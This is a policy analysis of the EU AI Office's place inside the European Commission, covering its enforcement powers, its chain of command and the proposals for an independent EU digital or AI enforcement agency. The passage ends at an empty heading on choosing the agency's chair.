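# Should the EU AI Office be independent? Proposals for a separate EU AI agency

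## The AI Office's place, powers and leadership inside the Commission

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets the rules for them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an independent body instead, but the final law did not create one. Since 2025, researchers and policy advisers have proposed moving enforcement to a separate agency. How much such a move would change depends on who picks the head of the Office, who can give that person orders, who decides on fines, and who can hold the enforcer to account afterwards.

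### What the Office may do

The Commission has been able to use its powers over model developers since 2 August 2026. Acting through the Office, it can demand information and documents, get access to a model to test it, require the developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose a fine, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the powers start in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025.

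Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for tests and fines, the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it in order to test the model. It can ask for any level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers try.

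The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules on models, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, failing to carry out an ordered measure or denying the testers access.

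The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, extended the Office's reach from models to a large class of finished products. It made the Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a company's chatbot running on its own model. The Office also became responsible for AI inside the very large platforms and search engines regulated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities still oversee systems built on their maker's own model in several fields, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and regulated products such as medical devices.

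For the systems in its charge, the Office's officials can now enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can make a company's promises legally binding, and a company that does not comply faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. Makers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the Office. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months. The Office may also run an EU-level regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new systems before they go on sale. The inspection powers apply to AI systems but not to the models themselves, for which the Commission still relies on requests, tests and ordered measures.

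### What the Office is in law

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. It was established by the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which Commissioner Thierry Breton signed. Article 1 makes the Office part of the administrative structure of DG CNECT, the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology. The preamble puts it under that department's annual management plan, and a footnote specifies that, despite its name, it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules. The Office investigates possible infringements and helps prepare decisions, which the Commission then takes. The same Office must also promote the use of AI and European competitiveness.

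The AI Act takes the same approach. Article 3(47), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 64*, defines the Office as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of the rules. It also provides that every reference to the Office means the Commission. Under Article 64, the Commission develops its expertise "through the AI Office". Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models, and under Article 101 the Commission imposes fines.

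In the Omnibus's new articles, "the AI Office" still means the Commission, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU left Articles 3(47), 88 and 101 unchanged. The Office therefore gained considerable power in 2026 but no autonomy. The new wording makes this easier to misread, because it says "the AI Office" opens investigations, adopts decisions and sets fines, which sounds like an authority acting in its own name.

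### The chain of command

Lucilla Sioli heads the Office, with the rank of director. She is an economist and has been a Commission civil servant since 1997, according to the OECD's *2024 GPAI Summit Serbia*. Her superior is Roberto Viola, director-general of DG CNECT since 2015. Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists both in post in 2026. Viola answers to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty. In October, Uuk (2026) still described her as the EU's tech chief in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

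Virkkunen does not have the final say either, because she is one of 27 members of the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, which has one member per EU country and makes decisions collectively. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, assigns the portfolios. Under the European Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), she can reassign them mid-term, and a commissioner must resign if she asks.

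Some members of Parliament worried early about who would get Sioli's job. In April 2024 Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024), in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, asked the Commission how it would choose the director and attract international experts, and whether the candidates would appear at public hearings before Parliament. The three, who came from the Greens, the liberals and the centre-right, wanted an expert in both AI technology and its governance who would "stand strong in the face of unprecedented lobbying efforts".

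In mid-May Viola declined to discuss the selection, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). A week later Euronews (2024) named Sioli as one of the contenders and repeated the Commission's statement that it would start looking for candidates once the Act had appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette. *EU AI Office unveils broader structure and plans for guidance* (Brandstätter and Hersey, 2024) reported that Sioli was confirmed in the post on 29 May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal six weeks later, on 12 July.

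Sioli had until then been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024), and Table.Media described the new Office as a restructuring of DG CNECT's former Department A. So the Commission seems mostly to have reorganised a directorate and kept an experienced insider in charge. That was a defensible choice for an office that had to start work at once, and the three MEPs had set out demands in advance rather than objected to Sioli herself. They also had little legal support for those demands, because the founding decision has no article about a head of the Office or hearings in Parliament.

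### How many people work there

Staff figures for the AI Office differ because they measure different things. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gave a total of more than 125 staff in May 2026. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told an MEP in mid-2026 that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit.

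The total covers six units, up from the five that Jackson (2024), in *What is the EU's AI Office?*, counted at the launch. Their subjects include robotics, health, innovation policy and "AI for Societal Good", and much of that work is unrelated to policing developers. The size of the safety unit matters more for enforcement, as does the number of lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit, for which there is no separate figure. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. In late September the *New York Times* still put the unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk's summary. The unit may grow, as the Office advertised 40 posts for technical, legal and operational staff in August, according to De Biase (2026), in *L'AI Office si rafforza*.

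### A fine, from the safety unit to the College

Suppose the safety unit suspects that the developer with the €20 billion turnover has released a model without properly assessing its risks. The unit requests documents, is not satisfied with them, and wants to test the model. By this point it depends on its superiors. Sioli and Viola decide how much staff time the case gets within the department's management plan. Compulsory access to the model requires a formal Commission decision, and the Commission also appoints any outside experts.

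The next step is opening proceedings, which the European Commission left itself free to decide. It "may" initiate them, but has no duty or deadline to do so. A superior who doesn't want the case can leave it unopened. This is probably the easiest stage at which to stop a fine, since the public need not know that anyone proposed one. In an emergency, the Commission can act before opening proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market temporarily, but that also requires a decision.

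If the case goes ahead, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. The reply is limited to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can also see the file, partly through outside lawyers and experts bound by confidentiality. These delays protect the developer's right to a hearing and would exist under any enforcer.

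Then the draft fine leaves the Office. If it goes to one of the College's weekly meetings, the rules of procedure create several more gates:

- A commissioner, presumably Virkkunen, must ask the president to put the fine on the agenda, normally at least nine working days ahead. The request has to state how far consultation with the other Commission departments has got.
- Von der Leyen sets the agenda. She can leave the item off or hold it for a later week.
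- The commissioners' heads of cabinet, their political chiefs of staff, go through the item beforehand. If they agree, the College can adopt it without debate. If they do not, the disagreement goes up to the commissioners or the item waits.
- In the College a majority of all members must support the fine, which means 14 of 27. The president chooses whether a vote concerns the original draft or an amended one, so the sum can still shrink at the table.

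The College can act without meeting, because the European Commission has a written procedure and two procedures for delegating decisions. Routine steps such as information requests may well be handled through one of these. A fine of several hundred million euros on a leading AI company looks like the "politically sensitive" business that generally goes to a meeting, though the Commission could choose another procedure.

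Delay can end a case only after several years. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court.

### Who can do something about the result

A developer that objects to its fine can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or raise it. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. This is a strong check on the fines the Commission imposes but a much weaker one on those it never proposes, because a judge has little to examine when no case was opened. The check is somewhat stronger once proceedings are open, because the Commission can drop them only by a decision, and if a company that builds on the model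 had complained, that company can comment first.

Parliament can put questions to the Commission, call Virkkunen before a committee and, in an extreme case, dismiss the whole College by a two-thirds vote. It cannot order or cancel a fine. The European Ombudsman, whom Parliament elects, investigates maladministration by EU institutions, such as undue delay or an unjustified refusal to release documents. The Ombudsman can recommend a remedy but cannot impose it, and cannot investigate facts that are before a court.

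### Kinds of EU body, and kinds of independence

A Commission department such as DG CNECT has no legal personality, and the Commission can reorganise it by its own decision, as it did in January 2024. An executive agency is legally separate, but the Commission creates and supervises it to run spending programmes, and it cannot enforce law against companies. Advocates of a separate enforcer therefore mean a decentralised EU agency, which Parliament and the national governments set up through a dedicated law, with legal personality, a board, a director and a budget. A recent example is the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which dates from 2024 and will supervise and fine some financial firms directly.

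"Independent" can mean at least five things here, and a body can have some of them without the others. The simplest is legal personality, which lets a body sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The Office has none, so a developer that contests a fine sues the Commission. The Office is only partly free from instructions. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, which gives the Office some protection from national governments, but nothing protects it from the commissioners. Protected tenure would give the Office's head a fixed term and narrow the grounds for dismissal, but the founding decision does neither.

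The Office has no budget of its own. Its officials come from DG CNECT and its operating money from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The Omnibus added a right to "adequate resources" but specified no amount, which is still decided through the ordinary budget procedure. The fifth meaning of independence is the power to make decisions. A body could lack this power even if it had its own seal, a director who is hard to remove and a secure income, because it could still have to send every draft fine to the College of Commissioners for a decision.

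## The independent AI Office that the European Parliament voted for

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, contained no AI Office. National authorities would enforce the law, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board would advise the Commission. The Board's members would be the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The Commission would chair and convene the Board and prepare its agenda, and the Board could adopt rules of procedure only with the Commission's consent (European Parliament, 2024). According to *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023), the draft also had no specific obligations for general-purpose AI, so there were no model rules for a central body to enforce.

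### From near-agency to coordinator

In late 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the rapporteurs (the MEPs steering the bill through Parliament), proposed replacing the Board with an AI Office. It would have had its own legal personality, funding and staff, and Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook* described it as "a little short of a new EU agency". If national authorities seriously disagreed about which of them should handle a case, the Office would have settled the matter within three months by a binding decision. This power would have applied to authorities, not companies.

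The idea of an AI agency was already familiar. Conservative MEPs had objected to the cost, and according to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*, member states had also pushed back.

On 24 February 2023, after a long session among MEPs, the rapporteurs circulated a version with a much smaller Office. Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, wrote that this was "possibly" a response to concerns about a lack of resources. This is a reporter's guess, but the earlier objections about cost make it plausible. In the new version, the Commission would issue the binding decision when authorities disagreed about a dangerous system that broke the rules. The Office kept that role only for systems that were dangerous despite following the rules. Bertuzzi attributed the mismatch to political bargaining.

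Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote covered more than 700 amendments on subjects including facial recognition and copyright, so the margin doesn't show how many MEPs cared about an independent Office.

### Who would have run it

Amendment 525 made Parliament's proposed Office "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality, and Amendment 527 based it in Brussels. A management board would set its strategy, adopt its budget and appoint its executive director. Each country would have a single national supervisory authority for the Act, with one vote on the board. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its Fundamental Rights Agency would each have a seat without a vote.

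The national authorities would therefore have chosen the head, and Parliament gave itself no part in the appointment. In April 2024, three MEPs asked the Commission about public hearings for the candidates, which Parliament's own design had not included.

The director could "neither seek nor take instructions" from any government or other body, though this did not limit the board's authority or the existing powers of the EU institutions. The director was less protected against dismissal. The board could extend or "curtail" the director's term or remove the director, and the amendments left it to the board to set the length of the term and the grounds for removal. The Office was to be "adequately funded and staffed", but the amendments specified no amount or source of income.

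This design would have made the Office independent of the Commission, but less clearly of national governments. Amendment 558 barred members of the national authorities from taking instructions from anyone. But Amendment 122, which changed the preamble, gave the member states "strategic direction and control" of the Office through the same board. A government with informal influence over its national authority would therefore have had some influence over the Office too.

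The Office would have been accountable to Parliament and to the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers. Either could have summoned the director to a hearing and asked for a report. The board would also have had to send both an annual report, and the EU's rules on public access to documents would have applied.

### What it could have done to a model developer

Amendment 529 lists 19 tasks, mostly advising, coordinating, mediating or collecting expertise. A few concern foundation models, Parliament's name for general-purpose AI models. The Office would monitor them and hold a regular dialogue with their developers about compliance and about good practice in self-governance. It would issue guidelines on what counts as a large training run, keep a record of the known ones and publish a yearly report on foundation models with policy options. Under a separate article, it would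 help develop ways to measure and benchmark them. None of these provisions lets the Office demand a document, test a model, order a change or impose a fine.

In the earlier example of a developer with a turnover of €20 billion that releases a model without properly assessing its risks, Parliament's proposed Office could have raised the problem in its dialogue with the company. If the company refused to fix it, a national authority would have had to act. If that authority suspected a widespread infringement, or one likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one country, it would have had to inform the Office and could have asked its counterparts to join an investigation. The Office would have coordinated, but under Amendment 612 "investigation powers shall remain within the competence of the national supervisory authorities".

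The maximum fine for this developer would have been 2% of its worldwide turnover, or €400 million, compared with €600 million under the final law. A national authority would have imposed the fine and told the Office in a yearly report. The Office would have influenced the amount only indirectly, because member states had to align their penalty rules with guidelines from the Commission and the Office. It is also hard to say which authority would have led the case, because Amendment 565 gave the lead to the country "where the infringement took place", which doesn't clearly identify one country when people can use a model online in all 27 member states.

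Amendment 617 would have given the Office one power beyond coordination, which was to decide whether a national measure against an AI system that complied with the rules but was still dangerous was justified. Bertuzzi had noticed this remnant in February. The drafting is still muddled, because in the next amendment the Commission sends out "its decision". The Office would have been judging the national authority's measure and could not have punished the company.

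| | Parliament's proposed Office (June 2023) | AI Office under the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the head | A board of national authorities | The Commission |
| Who can give the head orders | The board | The director-general and the commissioners |
| Who investigates model developers | National authorities, with the Office coordinating | The Commission, through the Office |
| Who fines them | National authorities | The Commission |
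| Who can question the head or the head's superiors | Parliament and the Council, by summoning the director | Parliament, by calling the commissioner |

Parliament voted for an independent office that would coordinate enforcement, but the final law gave the office enforcement powers without making it independent. Waem and Demircan observe that none of the institutions had wanted the EU itself to enforce the Act. That is in some tension with Tudorache's argument, which they quote, that no member state could properly handle the big companies alone. In June 2023, he proposed that the national authorities work together.

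In the preamble, Parliament said that the EU should consider creating "an AI agency" if the Office proved insufficient for consistent application and cross-border enforcement. The proposed Office already had the form of a decentralised EU agency, so Parliament seems to have meant a body with stronger powers.

### How the Office ended up in the Commission

The Council wanted to keep the Board and give the member states more control of it. Each country would have one representative, one of these representatives would chair the Board, and the Commission would attend without a vote. Waem and Demircan describe this Board as little more than a place for member states to consult one another.

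The trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, began on the day of Parliament's vote. In late October governance was still one of three main obstacles, according to Fleming-Jones's *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* (2023). On 7 November Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, as Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reported. MEPs discussed a compromise with both an AI Office and a Board on 21 November, according to IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023).

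A week later the presidency asked the governments' ambassadors to accept the whole plan. Its note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), gives the only documented reason for hosting the AI Office in the Commission, which is that this "would ensure the most effective use of resources". National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products obey EU law, would continue to supervise AI systems. The Office would provide the "new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement" that the presidency said the new rules for general-purpose models needed.

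A draft paragraph for the preamble, attached to the note, called for synergies with the structures that already enforced other laws at EU level. This probably referred to the Digital Services Act, since the Commission supervises the largest platforms under that law. The note did not compare an independent body with a Commission department or explain what was wrong with Parliament's version.

The attached articles already contained most of the enforcement powers in the final law. Many of them named the enforcer as "[Commission/AI Office]", apparently because the negotiators had not settled on the wording. The choice had limited effect, because the draft gave the Commission exclusive power over the models in either case.

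The note presented central enforcement as a consequence of the new model rules, because governments that accepted the rules would need someone to enforce them. The governments kept what they cared about most, national supervision of AI systems and a Board based on the Council's text. Parliament's advisory forum for companies, civil society and academics also remained.

The last round of talks took 37 hours and ended on 8 December 2023 (Breton 2023, *Statement by Commissioner Breton*). Under the provisional agreement, which Algolia's *Title-Vi-Governances* reproduces unofficially, the Commission sets up the Office by its own decision. The same chapter requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Act has no such clause for the Office.

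Parliament's reasons for giving up the independent body can only be inferred. It may have accepted the loss in return for EU-level fines and investigations, which its own text had not contained. Time pressure may also have mattered, because the institutions wanted a deal by the end of the year and a Commission department required no negotiation over a board, a director or a separate budget. Both explanations fit the sequence of events, as does the old resistance to paying for an agency.

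### The promise to look again

The final law left out Parliament's independent Office but kept two of Parliament's review requirements almost word for word. Amendment 700 required the Commission to evaluate the Office two years after the Act began to apply, and Amendment 707 required an assessment after five years of whether the EU needed an agency. The copy of the provisional agreement in Algolia's *Article 84* shows that the negotiators also added the agency question to the Act's general review, due after three years, which was two years earlier than Parliament had asked.

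That is why some accounts of the review give 2028 and others 2029. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets these deadlines:

- By 2 August 2028 the Commission must evaluate how the Office functions, whether it has sufficient powers, and whether to upgrade "its enforcement competences" and increase its resources.
- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, the general review must cover the structure of enforcement and "the possible need for a Union agency".
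- By 2 August 2031 the Commission must separately assess how enforcement has gone in the first years and, where appropriate, propose an agency.

The wording on the 2028 evaluation has hardly changed from Parliament's version, but the Commission will now examine one of its own departments instead of a body outside itself. The questions are about powers and resources, not independence. The agency reviews can go further, but the Commission writes those too. Although it must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and others, it decides whether a proposal is "appropriate", and new EU laws normally have to start with a Commission proposal.

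The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not amend Article 112, which sets these deadlines. It did, however, postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and to 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. The second date is also the deadline for evaluating the Office. By then, the Commission will have two years of enforcement against model developers to assess, but only eight months under the first group of high-risk rules and none under the second.

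Parliament's position of 16 June 2026 on the Omnibus gave the Office more enforcement powers but left it inside the Commission instead of bringing back the independent Office (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The plenary adopted only one amendment, a compromise already agreed with the Council, which replaced the amendments Parliament had adopted on 26 March. The position therefore shows what MEPs accepted, which may be less than some of them wanted.

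## The case for a separate enforcement agency

Advocates of a separate agency argue that the Commission's other work exposes its enforcement to foreign pressure. The Commission proposes EU laws, negotiates trade for the EU and enforces digital rules against companies that are mostly American. A foreign government that dislikes a fine can press for leniency in talks about something else, such as steel tariffs. The economist Mario Mariniello called this exposure to "blackmail" in the think tank Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), and thought it would be surprising if trade had no influence on enforcement.

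In *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) add that the Commission also evaluates the laws it writes and enforces. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, one of the three MEPs who asked in 2024 how the Commission would choose the AI Office's director. Maria Koomen is a technology and democracy analyst. Both write in a personal capacity.

Pressure can also come from inside the EU, because the Commission needs national governments to support its laws and budgets. That gives it a reason to spare companies those governments care about. In AI the obvious candidate would be Mistral, the French model developer, though Zenner and Koomen give no such case. Mariniello also worries that the Commission might punish foreign companies too harshly in order to help European ones. An American company that believes the Commission is targeting it might therefore want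 an independent enforcer too.

The US links trade and digital rules. In November 2025 it demanded digital concessions in return for relief from steel tariffs, according to Mariniello's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (Bruegel, 2026). In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his government was talking to the Commission "really for the first time ever" about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the market power of the largest platforms. ITIF, an American think tank that favours retaliation, quotes him in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).

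### The incidents behind the argument

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. Zenner and Koomen (2026) write in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* that the Commission delayed both decisions after US tariff threats.

On 2 September 2025 the news service MLex reported that the Commission had suspended an antitrust fine on Google hours before the announcement because Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič opposed it. He reportedly feared for the trade truce with the United States, according to Bertuzzi's *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*. The Commission denied the report and said it had not taken any decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion three days after the MLex report, so any delay was short.

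The most serious allegation is that von der Leyen personally stepped in to stop a DMA fine on Google. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* and the news service Capital Forum reported this, according to heise online's *Halt of Google fine?* The Commission's competition department had planned to impose a fine in the single-digit billions in March 2026, according to Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’*. Civil society groups protested to von der Leyen in a letter on 5 May, published by Check My Ads (2026), but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the decision to delay. Zenner and Koomen present her intervention as a fact.

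They do not mention that the Commission did eventually fine Google. On 23 July it fined the company €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting app developers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The total was 0.22% of Google's turnover, against a legal maximum of 10% (The New Indian Express, *EU fines Google 890 million Euros, drawing fresh US ire*, 2026). If the earlier reports were right, the fine came four months late and was smaller than planned. Political pressure could explain the delay and the reduction, but so could ordinary legal work on the case.

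The next day President Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, the American procedure for imposing tariffs over unfair trade practices. He predicted that the EU's penalties would be "entirely" reversed (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). The Section 301 findings that Greer's office published against 14 economies in November concerned manufacturing overcapacity, not digital rules (USTR, 2026).

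All these cases fall under the DMA or general competition law, not the AI Act. The Commission could not fine model developers under the AI Act until August 2026. The argument for an AI agency therefore rests on an analogy, but a reasonable one, since the same College would decide on the fines and many of the same companies would pay them.

Mariniello's older examples give weaker support for a separate agency. The Commission shelved a digital tax in 2021 and removed sovereignty requirements from a cloud certification scheme in 2024, both times after American threats. An enforcement agency would not have prevented these concessions, because they concerned the content of the rules, which the Commission would still propose.

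He also concedes in the 2026 paper that there was "as yet no evidence" that the Commission had wrongly enforced the DMA, the Digital Services Act (DSA) or the AI Act. Courts had not yet reviewed the Commission's few decisions, and the AI Act's rules for AI models were not yet enforceable. Outsiders also rarely have the information to show that the Commission should have opened a case. He therefore claims only that the risk of distortion has grown.

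### Why an enforcer that cannot give way might help

Mariniello uses a simple game to show how delegation could protect enforcement. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the United States chooses whether to impose tariffs. Suppose the EU gains 3 from enforcement, for example through better competition, and the United States loses 2. In a trade war, the EU loses 5 and the United States loses 4. The numbers are invented but consistent with his two assumptions: the EU gains more from enforcement than the United States loses, and the EU loses more from a trade war than it gains from enforcement.

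| | US imposes tariffs | US does not impose tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing, whether or not the United States imposes tariffs. Enforcing raises its payoff from 0 to 3 without tariffs and from −5 to −2 with them. The United States does better without tariffs whether or not the EU enforces. So the EU enforces, the United States objects but doesn't impose tariffs, and the payoffs are 3 for the EU and −2 for the United States.

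Now suppose the United States commits to imposing tariffs whenever the EU enforces, even though they would hurt Americans too. If the Commission believes this, it expects −2 from enforcing and 0 from dropping the case, so it drops the case. The threat means the United States avoids a loss of 2 without having to impose the tariffs.

An independent agency removes the bottom row of the table, because the Commission can no longer offer to drop the case and the agency has no trade deal to protect. The United States must then choose between −2 without tariffs and −6 with them. Retaliation would gain it nothing, so a government that cares about these losses would let the fine stand. In his 2025 article, Mariniello compared this to burning a bridge behind you so that your opponent knows you cannot retreat.

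If the United States retaliates anyway, the EU ends up with −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get by giving way. With these numbers, the agency leaves the EU better off on average if the chance of retaliation is below 60%. At 60%, the expected loss from a trade war is 3, which cancels the gain from enforcement. The agency looks better for the EU if the game repeats, because a year of tariffs leaves it with −2, but if Washington then gives up, enforcement brings in 3 the next year.

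Much of this argument depends on whether tariffs hurt the government that imposes them. Mariniello notes that the Trump administration's tariffs on Canadian and Mexican vehicle content damaged American manufacturers. But a president who gains votes or bargaining power elsewhere from a tariff may not care that it fails to stop a fine. Mariniello accepts that threats would continue, as they have in Britain. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened retaliation after Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating the social network X. He considers the threat empty because the British government doesn't control Ofcom's investigations. The case supports him only if the United States did not eventually retaliate, and it was too early to know that when he wrote.

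Even with a separate agency, the Commission could propose weaker laws, and Parliament and the national governments could pass them. But that would be slower and more public than leaving a fine off the agenda of the College of Commissioners, and the added delay and publicity are probably the most realistic protection an agency would offer.

### Whether independence improves enforcement

The game assumes that an independent agency would enforce the rules properly. Mariniello cites several studies on this and calls the empirical evidence limited. Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence had better reputations for the quality of their work, as did larger authorities. But they measured perceived quality, and countries that grant independence may differ in other ways that also improve their regulators.

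Formal independence may not be enough. T.-C. Ma (2010) found that genuine independence improved antitrust and merger enforcement, but that the effect disappeared where the government kept some political control over a formally independent authority. M. Guidi (2015) confirmed this in a study of EU competition policy. Koop and Hanretty, by contrast, found a benefit from formal independence, but they measured a different outcome, so both findings could be right. For an AI agency, Ma's and Guidi's results suggest considering who funds the agency and who can replace its leaders, as well as what its founding law says.

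Koop and Jacint Jordana (2022) surveyed the wider literature, in which studies of utilities and financial services tended to find that independence either significantly improved outcomes or had no significant effect. Independence therefore looks promising, but Mariniello's conclusion that delegation would "greatly improve" digital enforcement is stronger than the evidence he cites.

Mariniello also argues that interference distorts enforcement, citing T. Lambert (2019), who found that US regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. However, several US bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are already separate from the government's departments, so the finding is also evidence that companies can influence an agency without going through politicians.

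### The model: AMLA

Mariniello and the most detailed agency plan both borrow from the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will supervise 40 large cross-border financial groups. AMLA should be fully operational in about 2028, four years after its creation, with slightly more than 400 staff. Half of the staff will supervise companies directly, in joint teams with officials from national authorities.

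AMLA's executive board, a chair and five independent full-time members, decides on breaches and fines. The Commission proposes candidates for the chair, Parliament examines them and the Council appoints one. Only the Council can remove the chair, for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The financial firms pay fees based on their size and risk, which makes it harder for politicians to underfund AMLA. Companies can challenge its decisions before the Court of Justice.

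The creation of the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) shows that EU governments are willing to let an agency fine private companies. AMLA is still being set up, so it is too early to tell whether such an agency enforces well.

### The Digital Enforcement Agency

Zenner and Koomen want the EU to act in three stages. In 2027 it would create a forum where EU bodies for data, platforms, AI and other fields coordinate. During the 2028–2034 budget period it would set up a Digital Enforcement Agency. Later, all 27 member states would have to agree to change the EU treaties to give independent enforcement a firmer legal basis.

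The agency would take over the premises, administration and some staff contracts of the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), a Brussels body whose spending programmes would move to other executive agencies. Zenner and Koomen chose HaDEA because the Commission reshuffles its executive agencies with every long-term budget anyway, and nobody has much reason to defend this one in its present form. They also want a complete proposal ready before the Commission's reviews of the AI Office in 2028 and 2029.

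Converting HaDEA would save less than the proposal's summary suggests ("no new EU agency, no standalone legislative proposal"). Executive agencies such as HaDEA cannot enforce law against companies, so the detailed plan requires a founding law to turn it into a decentralised EU agency, as well as amendments to the AI Act, the DMA, the DSA and two data laws. Reusing HaDEA would save on offices and personnel systems, but Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on who runs the agency and what it can do.

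#### Staff and money

Zenner and Koomen estimate that the agency would need 450 to 500 people. They apply AMLA's ratio of ten staff per supervised company separately to four areas of work. This gives 70 people for the DMA, 180 for online safety, 140 for AI models and data, and 80 for "democratic integrity", or 470 in total. Because many companies appear in several areas, the agency would supervise only 20 to 24 companies, with about 20 staff for each. That is double AMLA's ratio because a company such as Google would have several teams working on it.

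About 350 of the staff would come from the Commission's enforcement units and the other 100 to 150 from national governments, civil society and industry. The 350 includes planned posts that do not exist yet. The 140 people working on models and data would be many more than the roughly 40 in the AI safety unit, but they would also handle data cases.

Dedicated budget lines and company fees would fund the agency. The DSA charges the largest platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. The AI Act has no equivalent for model developers, so the EU would have to add one. A fee based on net income would bring in nothing from a developer that runs at a loss, however much supervision its models need. It would be safer to base the fee on turnover or computing power.

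#### Who would decide what

The Commission would still decide which platforms count as very large and which AI models fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk, a power known as designation. The agency would investigate, inspect, audit and fine. Zenner and Koomen separate these powers because designation involves more policy judgement, and EU case law (the Meroni doctrine) limits how much discretion an agency may have.

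In the earlier example of the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a joint team of agency and national staff would notice the developer's poor risk assessment, and the agency could open a case without asking Viola or Virkkunen. Its executive board, organised like AMLA's, would decide on the fine of up to €600 million. The case would never reach von der Leyen or the College. A Commission representative would sit on the board but could not vote.

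Mariniello's game works only for decisions that are moved out of the Commission, and the Commission would still control which models fall into the stricter category. The duty to assess systemic risks applies only to those models. The Commission's discretion is limited, because a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to belong in the category. But a government that wanted to protect a developer could still lobby the Commission over borderline cases, or over whether to designate a model below the threshold.

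The agency would also have deadlines for each stage of a case, based on the 12 to 15 months that new EU rules allow for cross-border data protection cases. If it missed a deadline, it would have to tell an independent oversight board. If the delay continued, a Board of Appeal could set a binding date. These measures address the risk that someone quietly leaves a case unopened or unfinished.

#### Choosing and removing the chair

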